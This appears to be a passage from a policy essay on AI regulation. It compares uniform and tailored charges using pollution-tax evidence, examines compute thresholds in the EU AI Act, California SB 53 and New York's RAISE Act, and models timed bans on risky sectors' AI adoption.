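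Something similar could happen with AI whenever computing capacity is short. Hospitals probably care more about fast answers than about a few dollars per thousand queries. If a uniform charge reduces office use, the servers respond faster and some hospitals run more triage. Suppose this offsets half of the fall in triage, so that triage's b is 10 instead of 20. Leaving aside the value of the shorter wait, the best uniform rate drops from $3.50 to $2.89. It is hard to say how often capacity is tight enough for this to matter.

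### Taxing or subsidising something nearby

A regulator who can't observe the harmful use may still be able to observe something that goes with it. *Externality-correcting Taxes and Regulation* (Christiansen and Smith, 2009) gives the example of traffic. A fuel tax applies equally to driving in a jammed city and on an empty road, but a tax on city parking spaces falls on city drivers, and a subsidy for public transport gives them an alternative to driving.

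*Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities* (Green and Sheshinski, 1976) shows that when a government cannot set separate rates for different people, taxes or subsidies on related goods can recover part of the loss from a uniform rate. In some cases, the best policy uses only the related goods, even though the government could also tax the harmful good. In the parking example, if congestion were the only harm from driving and every city trip ended in a taxed parking space, the parking tax could fully correct for congestion, and a fuel tax would only penalise rural drivers.

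For triage, the obvious substitute is a nurse. Suppose hospitals can hire agency nurses to sort the same patients, with no external harm, and that each $1 of subsidy per unit adds 20 units of nursing and removes 8 units of AI triage. With the uniform charge at $3.50, each unit of AI triage that disappears saves society $5.50. Each extra unit of nursing wastes something, because the hospital bought it only for the subsidy. The best subsidy balances the two:

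subsidy = 5.50 × 8 / 20 = $2.20

It cuts the daily loss by about $48, roughly a tenth of the $462.50. That is modest, but the regulator doesn't need to know who uses the model for what. The gain is larger when more hospitals switch per dollar of subsidy.

Taxing something that triage needs but memo drafting doesn't, such as access to patient records, could do more. A charge of $5.50 per unit on AI connections to hospital record systems, on top of the uniform $3.50, would raise the total for hospitals to the full $9. This charge would in effect be a sector-specific rule. It may also fall on harmless uses, as the uniform rate does, because billing software may use the same connection.

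Offices could get relief in the same way. Sempere (2000), in *Optimal Tax Rules, Pigou Taxation, and the "Double Dividend"*, notes that in some of Green and Sheshinski's cases the best policy subsidises a complement of the harmful good. This makes sense when a uniform charge has pushed harmless use too low. Subsidising office software that people use with AI drafting would bring back some of the 125 missing units, each worth up to $2.50 more than its harm.

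Regulating one use directly also changes the best uniform rate for all uses. In Christiansen and Smith's example, a workplace smoking ban affects how high the cigarette tax should be. If a medical regulator required checks that cut the harm from triage from $9 to $5 a unit, the best uniform rate would fall from $3.50 to $2.70. If sector rules dealt with all the use-specific harm, the uniform rate should fall to $1, the model-level harm alone, and leaving it at $3.50 would overcharge everybody.

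### What uniform rates have cost in pollution policy

Nobody can yet fill in the table for AI with real numbers. Economists have done it for air pollution, where a ton of the same gas or a gallon of the same fuel can do very different amounts of damage.

A uniform tax works poorly for petrol, because an old car emits far more pollution per gallon than a new one but both pay the same fuel tax. *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) estimates that the best possible uniform tax removes less than a third of the deadweight loss from this pollution. By the formula for the share removed, the standard deviation of harm would have to be more than 1.4 times its average, but the formula assumes that demand is a straight line, which is unlikely in practice.

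The tax performed this badly even though drivers of dirtier cars respond more to fuel prices, as Knittel and Sandler found in an earlier version of the paper, *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation* (2013). That pattern raises the best uniform rate, and it made the health benefits of a given tax about 90% larger than if emissions and responsiveness were unrelated. Even so, more than 75% of the loss remained in many years. Knittel and Sandler concluded that large improvements require treating different types of vehicle differently, for example by age.

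Kang tried a cheaper fix on the same estimates, a tax on miles driven whose rate varies with mileage. This helps only as far as a driver's mileage predicts how dirty the car is. It did 9.5% better than the best flat tax on miles, a gain of about $2.5 million a year. An AI regulator could similarly vary the charge with the volume each account buys, but there is no strong reason to think volume predicts harm. Kang's theory also shows that a cap or a ban beats any tax of this kind if the people who want a product most also do the most harm with it and the harm is large enough, because a price then mostly deters people who do less harm.

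The evidence on power plants is more favorable to uniform rates. The American market for sulfur dioxide permits let plants trade ton for ton, so every plant faced the same price per ton wherever its smoke went. *Efficient Pollution Regulations* (Muller and Mendelsohn 2007), a draft of a paper published two years later, estimated what that cost. Its computer model calculated the total national damage from air pollution, added one ton of one pollutant at one source, and calculated the damage again. It repeated this about 60,000 times to cover six pollutants and nearly 10,000 sources. A ton of fine particles released at ground level in Chicago did $23,000 of damage, compared with $5,200 for a ton released in a county 35 miles away.

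They then simulated two reforms for 660 coal-fired generating units, which produced more than 80% of the emissions in the market. In 2002 a permit cost $175 a ton, while the average ton from these units did $900 of damage. Raising the single price to $900 was worth between $1.8 billion and $3.3 billion a year. Then charging each unit for its own damage added only about $0.1 billion.

Part of the reason is that demand response falls as the price rises, whereas it is constant in the three-use example. In Muller and Mendelsohn's cost curves, a plant facing $175 a ton still has cheap ways to cut emissions, but a plant facing $900 has already used them. A $1 rise removes only about a tenth to a twentieth as many tons at $900 as at $175, so charging each plant correctly changes little.

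The published version, *Efficient Pollution Regulation* (Muller and Mendelsohn 2009), gives larger figures for the second reform, putting the savings from adjusting permits for each source's damage at $310 million to $940 million a year. It still finds that setting total emissions correctly and covering more sources could save many times more. For AI, this suggests checking whether a uniform rule is anywhere near the right strength before worrying about its uniformity. In the 2007 draft, the right strength depended heavily on the dollar value the model assigned to a death. With the US environmental agency's higher value, the average damage was $3,900 a ton instead of $900, but the relative damage from different sources barely changed. A regulator could therefore know quite well which AI uses are worse than others and still have little idea what the average rate should be.

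Fraas and Lutter (2012), in *Efficient Pollution Regulation*, replied that source-specific damage estimates were not ready for use in regulation. Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, found a different problem in another large American trading programme. They used its data to compare the undifferentiated market that the government had run with one that adjusted permits for the damage each source did. The adjusted market did worse because cutting emissions cost more than had been expected when the rules were set.

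The three-use example can't produce that result because it assumes the regulator knows every φ and b. If its estimates of either are wrong, separate charges can miss by more than a uniform rate would. Fowlie and Muller also found that separate prices for each source did better than separate permits. That fits Weitzman's formula if each additional unit does nearly the same harm, as Muller and Mendelsohn had found for sulfur dioxide from single sources.

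## Test whether training compute tracks harm

A regulator who can't tell uses apart can still vary the charge by basing it on something observable that tends to go with harm, as compute thresholds do. Whether this improves on a flat charge depends on how closely training compute tracks harm.

Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, showed how to measure the performance of any rule that charges by an imperfect indicator. The analyst plots each product's true external harm against the variable the rule uses and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. The line gives the best charge at each value of the variable. Its R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, is also the share of the possible gain that the rule can achieve. The possible gain is the improvement from the best flat charge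 to a perfectly tailored charge on every product.

The result follows from the loss formula for a uniform rate, ½Σb(t − φ)². If every product has the same demand response b, the loss is proportional to the sum of squared gaps between charge and harm, which a regression minimises. The analyst can therefore work out the share from data on harm and the rule's variable, without knowing b.

### Four models and a line

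An invented market has four models and a regulator who can see only their training compute. Customers of each model cut their use by 10 units a day for every extra dollar it costs.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Harm per unit | Flat charge | Charge that rises with the exponent | Charge with a line just below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding helper | 10^24 | $2 | $4 | $2 | $2 |
| Translation model | 10^25 | $1 | $4 | $4 | $4.67 |
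| Health chatbot | 10^25 | $7 | $4 | $4 | $4.67 |
| Largest assistant | 10^26 | $6 | $4 | $6 | $4.67 |
| Loss a day | | | $130 | $90 | $103 |

The flat charge of $4 loses $130 a day compared with four tailored charges. A charge that rises by $2 each time the exponent rises by one loses $90, so it recovers $40 of the $130 (R² = 0.31). All of the remaining loss comes from the translation model and the health chatbot. Both pay $4, although one does seven times as much harm as the other, and no charge based on compute can differ between them.

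A single threshold does worse, with an R² of about 0.21, because it turns the exponent into a yes-or-no variable. If the threshold is just below 10^25, the regulator can't charge the largest assistant more than the translation model. A threshold just above 10^25 gives the same R², because the regulator then charges the coding helper the same as the health chatbot.

Even 0.21 overstates how well a real threshold would do, because it assumes that models under the line pay the best charge for their group. Under most threshold laws, they owe little or nothing. If the coding helper pays nothing and the other three pay $4.67, the loss is $123 a day, only 5% less than under the flat charge. If the line is just above 10^25 and only the largest assistant pays, the loss is $270 a day, about twice the loss under the flat charge.

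Despite the R² of 0.31, the charge based on compute saves $360 of the $450 a day that this market would lose with no charge. The flat charge saves $320.

### When R² misleads

The shortcut assumes that the charge doesn't change the harm per unit. That assumption suits a tax better than a safety duty, which is meant to make each unit less harmful. For a duty, R² describes only the part of the effect that works through the price. The shortcut also assumes straight-line demand and competitive sellers who price at cost, but the market for the most capable AI models has few sellers.

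Another assumption is that customers of the products the rule gets most wrong are as sensitive to price as other customers. If the health chatbot's customers respond three times as strongly as the rest, the chatbot gets three times the weight in the regression, and the R² of the charge that rises with compute drops from 0.31 to 0.21. In the 2018 working paper with the same title, Jacobsen and colleagues show that this weighting gives the right answer whenever the analyst knows the demand responses.

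The compute-based charge does worse when customers switch between products. Suppose half of the customers who leave either the translation model or the health chatbot because of its price move to the other. Charging both $4 gives nobody a reason to move from the harmful model to the safer one, so the share of the gain that the charge achieves falls to 0.23, while R² stays at 0.31.

In general, R² overstates how much a rule can achieve if close substitutes have similar values of the variable the rule uses, and understates it if the rule's errors are similar for close substitutes. For AI, overstatement seems more likely, because a business choosing a model for a demanding task mostly compares models of about the same size.

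### A noisy measure and a missing variable

Jacobsen and colleagues applied the method to American fuel-economy rules, whose shadow tax on a car rises with the fuel it burns per mile. Fuel-economy ratings come from laboratory tests that don't match real driving exactly. After the government improved the tests, the economists compared the old ratings with the more accurate new ones. Rules based on the old, noisier ratings would still have achieved more than 95% of the gain.

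The same rules ignore how long cars last. A car that runs for 200,000 miles emits twice as much carbon dioxide as an equally efficient one scrapped at 100,000. Jacobsen and colleagues used records of cars' lifetime mileage to compare each model's fuel rating with its average lifetime emissions, and found that the ratings explained 29% of the variation in emissions (R² = 0.29). Across several versions of the estimate, the rules achieved about a quarter to a third of what a policy that also accounted for longevity could. This result held when the economists relaxed their main assumptions about demand.

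Their other two applications also give contrasting results. Ignoring where a refrigerator is plugged in sacrifices little efficiency, although some regions generate dirtier electricity than others. But realistic time-of-day electricity tariffs capture only a modest part of the gain from prices that track the hourly cost of generation.

Training compute has some measurement error too, but it is probably the harmless kind. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), compare the estimate from chips and training time with one based on the model's design:

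training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 6% of a detailed calculation. Over 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore fall below it by one method, at 0.8 × 10^25, and above it by the other, at 1.1 × 10^25. But training compute varies by many factors of ten between models, so an error of that size hardly affects R².

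What people do with a model, and how much, is the counterpart of a car's lifetime mileage. Two models with identical training runs can do very different amounts of harm if a translation agency uses one and hospital patients use the other. Counting training operations more carefully would not help, because the count doesn't measure how the model is used.

### The lines now in law

The main compute thresholds in force or about to take effect are in the EU, California and New York.

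| Law | Line | What else matters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add models, and developers can argue against inclusion | In force; line unchanged by the AI Omnibus |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties for firms with over $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties for firms with over $500 million in revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

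According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. These capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

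According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also put a model below the line into the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

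These powers could be worth more than a finer compute scale. In the four-model market, a line above 10^25 covers only the largest assistant. If the Commission adds the health chatbot, so that both models are charged $6.50 and the other two nothing, the daily loss falls from $270 to $27.50. That is 79% of the way from the flat charge to tailored charges, compared with 31% for the charge that rises with compute. The improvement depends on the Commission knowing that the chatbot is dangerous and the translation model isn't, which it can't learn from their compute.

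California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model by a fixed threshold, as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (text in AGORA, 2025, a database of AI laws). The count includes later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report on release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models in-house. That last duty covers models that may fall outside the EU's rules because the developer never sells them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

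New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended text uses the same 10^26 compute threshold as California's law but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

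Either state's compute threshold could change. Davis Wright Tremaine also described a federal executive order that directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a light national standard. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The list doesn't include how closely compute tracks harm, although the department must also review recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

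### What compute predicts

Developers have good reason to believe that more training compute makes a better model. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models, in which those trained with more compute were clearly better at predicting the next word or word fragment, which is the main training task. The link is weaker for measures closer to harm. Compute correlates weakly with average scores over many tests of ability, and it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood".

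Each weak link between compute and harm lowers R², the share of the variation in harm that compute accounts for. Suppose, using invented figures, that compute accounted for 70% of the variation in capability, and capability for 40% of the variation in harm. If compute affected harm only through capability, R² would be 0.7 × 0.4, or 28%. Erben and colleagues collect evidence about capability, which doesn't provide an estimate of the 40% figure.

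The relationship also changes over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later using about 4 × 10^23, far below any of the legal thresholds. If the original model could help someone attack a hospital's network, the later model could give the same help, unless the hospital had improved its defences.

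Erben and colleagues therefore see reasons both to lower and to raise the compute threshold. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, if the aim is to catch every model above some level of ability. If the aim is to examine the newest and most capable models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. They recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP. The Act's definition also supports raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a harm such as help with cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, whether or not a better model exists.

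Some of the compute that makes a model capable is also now used after release, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count it. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, improve their answers by doing more computing on each question, so a buyer who spends more on running a model can get more ability out of the same training run.

Some of the computing used to train a model is also easy to leave out. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move during training and only about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both steps, since the games were of little use for training any other model. Language model developers now use similar methods.

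In one experiment they cite, researchers raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Such models still lack the flexibility of large ones, and for now the most capable models seem to need a large initial training run. But the result shows that models trained with about the same compute can differ widely in ability.

### Compute as a first filter

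Lennart Heim, who worked on the JRC study, and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should be used as a first filter to identify which models need closer scrutiny, and that this scrutiny should determine which safeguards each model needs. This is the best case for compute thresholds, and it doesn't rely on a high R².

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. Developers can estimate it before training starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer usually knows that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. A cloud company that rents out the chips could help to check the estimate without seeing the model's design. Large training runs are also expensive, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Because compute is known before release, a rule based on it can cover incidents during testing.

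Compute also works fairly well as a coarse filter. Suppose the invented market also has eight small models at 10^23 FLOP that do no harm, each with the same demand response as the others. The best flat charge would then be $1.33, which would lose $343 a day. Charging $4 above a threshold between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and nothing below it, would lose only $130 a day, with an R² of 0.62. The threshold helps because it exempts the harmless models, but it does not improve the ranking of the four larger ones.

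A filter should sit where a closer look stops being worth its cost. The rule is to evaluate a model if

p × H > k

where p is the chance that a model of that size is dangerous, H is the harm that an evaluation would prevent if it is, and k is the cost of the evaluation. With k at $1 million and H at $20 million, evaluation makes sense if more than one model in twenty is dangerous. The line should therefore rise if the models just above it turn out to be safe.

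The number of models above the EU line matters just as much. Erben and colleagues projected how many would have crossed 10^25 FLOP by each of three dates up to August 2026, and their figures ranged from 25 to 2,007. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that people expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. If evaluating a model took six people a month, the AI Office's 36 staff could evaluate 72 a year. Twenty-five models would be manageable, but 2,007 would take almost 28 years.

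Raising the threshold would only help for a while. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs become ten times larger in about a year and a half, so a threshold raised from 10^25 to 10^26 would soon need raising again. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold every six months or having it automatically follow the largest known runs.

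The Commission has moved more slowly. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision, but by April 2026 the Commission hadn't committed to one. Some delay is understandable, since developers may plan products years ahead, which is harder if the threshold moves twice a year. But the delay also takes up evaluators' time that could go to newer models.

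Critics of compute thresholds worry more about the models they miss. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California bill covered models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. He warned that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A lower threshold could address the first objection but would require many more evaluations, and no compute threshold can address the second.

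A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 line. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information, while SB 1047 would also have imposed safety obligations on how they built their models, and this difference helps explain the reversal. When a duty is light, imposing it on the wrong model does little damage, so a weak proxy is good enough. In its 2025 report, the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto considered compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but thought it worked best in combination with other measures.

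### Reach and company size

One such measure is reach, the number of people who use a model directly. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 JRC study led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes a way to measure it. They are concerned with harm that comes from scale, whatever the model's abilities. A slightly biased answer does little damage once, but a model that gives it to millions of people every day could change what the public believes. The EU AI Act already lists reach among the criteria for adding a model to the systemic-risk category.

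CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a system in which developers would send the AI Office monthly user numbers, which most of them already track. Developers with only a few thousand users would be exempt, while models with millions could face more oversight.

Reach also matters because so many AI duties have fixed costs. Suppose a duty costs F a year and removes a share r of the harm φ from each unit of use. It is worth imposing if the number of units N is large enough:

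N > F / (r × φ)

If a duty costs $2 million and halves the harm, it is worth its cost for the health chatbot, which causes $7 of harm a unit, once customers use about 570,000 units a year. For the translation model, which causes $1 of harm a unit, customers would have to use 4 million. A compute threshold ignores the number of units used, N, so it can impose an expensive duty on a large model that hardly anyone uses.

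Unlike compute, reach is zero until a model is released, so a rule based on reach would not have covered OpenAI's in-house research model. Reach is also hard to measure for models whose weights are public.

Another JRC study, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*), proposes classifying models by their scores on a set of tests that experts would choose and update every six months. These scores should track dangerous abilities better than compute does, but they are available only after training. The study also had to include measures against developers who might deliberately lower their models' scores.

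Company revenue is the easiest of these measures to check. California and New York use it to spare smaller firms the heavier duties, which makes sense where low revenue means few users. It works badly when the harm comes from the model itself. A start-up could spend $200 million on training and have almost no revenue, and its model would be just as dangerous if stolen as one from a large company. Yet SB 53 requires only firms with revenue above $500 million to publish their security practices for unreleased weights. It would make more sense to use compute to set security duties, and reach to set duties that become more useful with each added customer.

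## Check whether a uniform rule gets the order of adoption right

Governments can use compute and reach to help decide which developers owe duties, but schools, banks and hospitals still choose when to start using AI. The timing matters when adoption is hard to undo. A school system that rebuilds its teaching around a chatbot may be unable to go back, even if later evidence shows that pupils are learning less. When a government can't yet rule out such harm, it has a reason to let some sectors start before others.

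In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman use a model to ask when each sector should adopt a new technology that might turn out to be dangerous, and whether the same tax on every sector can produce that timing.

### How the model works

The economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and α × Q_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. Q_N grows at rate g_N, which is faster than g_O, the growth rate of Q_O.

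The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. This covers disinformation and mass unemployment as well as anything worse. After a disaster, each sector still using the new technology does damage of δ × Q_N a year, where δ differs between sectors. Damage grows with Q_N because a more capable tool does more harm when misused. Sectors then want to return to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being unable to.

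At the start, people put the probability that a disaster will ever come at μ. If one is coming, it arrives at the rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Every quiet year makes people more confident that the technology is safe:

change in μ per year = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05 (an average wait of 20 years), μ falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Waiting therefore provides information but forgoes the extra output that the new technology would have produced.

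A sector should adopt when this year's extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. Where α and η are the same in every sector, this gives a single damage threshold:

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − r) / (μλη) − r / (ρ − g_O)]

Here r is Q_O/Q_N, the old technology's quality relative to the new one's, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. A sector should adopt once L rises above its δ. L rises over time because μ and r both fall, so the least harmful sectors should adopt first.

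Firms don't follow this rule, because the firm in sector i bears only part of the damage, γ. It adopts once L rises above γ, which is too early whenever γ is less than δ. The order can also be wrong, because firms adopt in order of γ rather than δ. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

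### The ideal tax for each sector

Left to themselves, firms ignore the damage δ − γ that falls on others. The ideal tax on sector i, paid each year that it uses the new technology before any disaster, is

τ_i = μλη × (δ_i − γ_i) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)

The product μλ is the chance that a disaster arrives this year, and η is the chance that the sector then gets stuck. The rest of the formula is the present value of the damage to others, which would start at (δ − γ) × Q_N a year and grow at g_N.

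This example has two sectors of equal size and uses the lower-growth version of Acemoglu and Lensman's calibration, in which ρ is 4%, g_O is 2%, g_N is 2.6%, λ is 0.05, η is 0.5, α is 1 and μ starts at 20%. Both technologies start with a quality of 1. The values of δ and γ are invented.

| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to society (δ) | 2 | 4 |
| Damage the firm bears (γ) | 1.5 | 1 |
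| Ideal tax in year 0 | 0.18 | 1.07 |
| Year of adoption with no rule | 24 | 18 |
| Ideal year of adoption | 29 | 40 |

For sector B, the chance of a disaster in the first year is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, and the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck is 0.5%. The damage to others would be 3 a year and growing, with a present value of 3/0.014, or about 214. Multiplying 214 by 0.5% gives a tax of 1.07. The same steps for A give a tax of 0.5/0.014 × 0.5%, or 0.18.

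A sector should adopt the new technology when L reaches its δ. By year 29, μ has fallen to about 5.5% and the old technology is 84% as good as the new one, so L is roughly 1 + 0.014 × (115 − 42), or 2. That equals A's δ, so A should adopt. L doesn't reach B's δ of 4 until almost year 40, but the firm in sector B adopts in year 18, when L passes 1, which is 22 years too early.

In year 18 the ideal tax on B is about 0.79, roughly half the output the sector could produce with the new technology. By year 40 it has fallen to 0.50, less than a fifth of that output, and the firm is willing to pay it. The tax falls because μ shrinks faster than Q_N grows. If growth outpaced learning (g_N above λ), the tax would never approach zero, however long the calm lasted.

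### Why one tax can't change who goes first

Suppose the government has to charge both sectors the same tax. A and B gain the same output from switching and pay the same tax, so only γ makes their adoption dates differ. B's firm expects to bear less damage than A's, so any tax low enough for A to adopt is also low enough for B. A tax based on the average of the two gaps between δ and γ, 1.75, would delay B to about year 34 and A to about year 36, so B would still adopt first. A compute threshold has the same limitation, since its duties don't vary with use.

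A single tax can reach the ideal if firms bear more damage themselves in the sectors that do more damage to society. Suppose the damage firms bear, γ, is the square root of the damage to society, δ, as in one of Acemoglu and Lensman's simulations. Firms bear 1.41 in a sector with δ = 2, and 2 in a sector with δ = 4. The right tax for every sector is about 0.12 in year 29, when the less harmful sector should adopt, and 0.33 in year 40, when the other should. One rate works despite the unequal damage because only one sector, the one about to switch, responds to it at a time. Diamond's formula likewise gives no weight to a use that doesn't respond to the charge.

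In the two-sector example the order is reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out the best single tax for that case in their *Online Appendix*. The government can't admit A alone, and admitting B alone is the worst choice, so it has to keep both sectors out or let both in. It should keep the tax high until L reaches the average δ of 3, and then drop it. That happens in year 35, six years too late for A and more than four years too early for B.

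### Barring the most harmful sectors for a time

Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to bar every sector with δ above some line from using the new technology until a set date, and leave the other sectors free. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but "timed ban" is a clearer name. A regulatory sandbox is usually a controlled environment where firms develop and test products, such as the ones for AI systems that Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires member states to set up.

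If every firm bears less than the full damage, some timed ban improves on having no rule. A ban that ends just after the first barred firm would have adopted delays only firms that were adopting too early. The government can then lengthen the ban until the gain from holding back sectors that aren't ready equals the loss from holding back those that are.

The table compares the policies in the two-sector example. The loss is the expected shortfall from the ideal, discounted to year 0, and its unit is one year of one sector's initial output.

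| Policy | A adopts in year | B adopts in year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 | 18 | 2.89 |
| Best single tax | 35 | 35 | 0.21 |
| Ban on B until year 40 | 24 | 40 | 0.08 |
| Ban on B and a tax set for A | 29 | 40 | 0 |

The ban puts the sectors in the right order, but A still adopts five years early. A uniform tax set at A's ideal rate corrects that, and it is too low to keep B out once the ban ends. With only two sectors, the two policies together reach the ideal. With many sectors behind the same ban, some would wait too long and others not long enough, but Acemoglu and Lensman still find that the combination is better than either policy alone.

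Although the single tax does poorly on the order of adoption, it removes 93% of the loss. Most of the loss comes from B adopting 22 years early, which any strong delay prevents. As with sulfur dioxide, getting the strength of the rule roughly right matters more here than tailoring it perfectly.

Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for the EU's approach of regulating AI according to its intended use, but the results support it only in part. The EU AI Act's high-risk list sorts uses by danger, as a timed ban requires, but a listed use can start as soon as the provider meets its duties. The Act's outright bans have no end date. Acemoglu and Lensman also want regulators to update their policies as AI becomes more capable and society learns more about the risks.

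### Forty years or almost sixty

In Acemoglu and Lensman's simulations, it takes about 40 years before every sector should be using the new technology if the growth rate g_N is 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it is 3.8%. These figures follow from the assumed parameters and are not forecasts. The two growth rates add 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points to a 2% trend, based on a 2023 forecast of the boost from automation. The simulations assume a 20% chance of disaster, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They also assume that damages range from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology.

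The dates depend heavily on the assumed initial chance of disaster. Under the paper's formula, lowering it from 20% to 10% would bring full adoption forward from about year 43 to year 32. Year 0 is when the two technologies are equally good, and AI already outperforms older methods at many tasks, so it doesn't correspond to any calendar date.

At 3.8% growth, the least harmful sector should start around year 9 instead of year 18, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner. But sector B should wait until about year 54 instead of year 40, because faster growth increases the damage if a sector gets stuck. Delay is also a smaller loss when growth is faster, because most of the technology's value then lies far in the future.

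The result reverses if the damage doesn't grow with the technology. In the appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman set the damage in each sector at a fixed amount, and faster growth then speeds up adoption. The same happens in the main model for sectors whose damage is smaller than their output. So a regulator who sees AI improving faster than expected should lengthen the wait only for sectors where better models would do much more harm, which probably includes disinformation but not meeting scheduling.

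### If society is risk-averse

The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses a different model to show how much the best policy depends on attitudes to risk. In one example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the best policy is to run AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With a standard, somewhat higher degree of risk aversion, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction and a 57% rise in consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, it is best not to start at either level of risk aversion.

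Jones says he made up the risk figures, and his model has no sectors and no learning. He also finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI lengthens their lives as well as raising their incomes. But his results suggest that risk-neutral waiting times are too short for sectors where the damage would be large relative to the whole economy.

Risk aversion could also change the case for a uniform rule. Acemoglu and Lensman note that their results are the same whether one disaster hits every sector at once or each sector has its own. A risk-averse society would care about the difference, because losses in many sectors at once are harder to bear. Whether one more sector should start using AI would then depend partly on how many others already use it, which sector regulators would not normally track.

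### If people learn by using the technology

In the model, people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He compares it with learning by doing, where harm shows up only in proportion to use.

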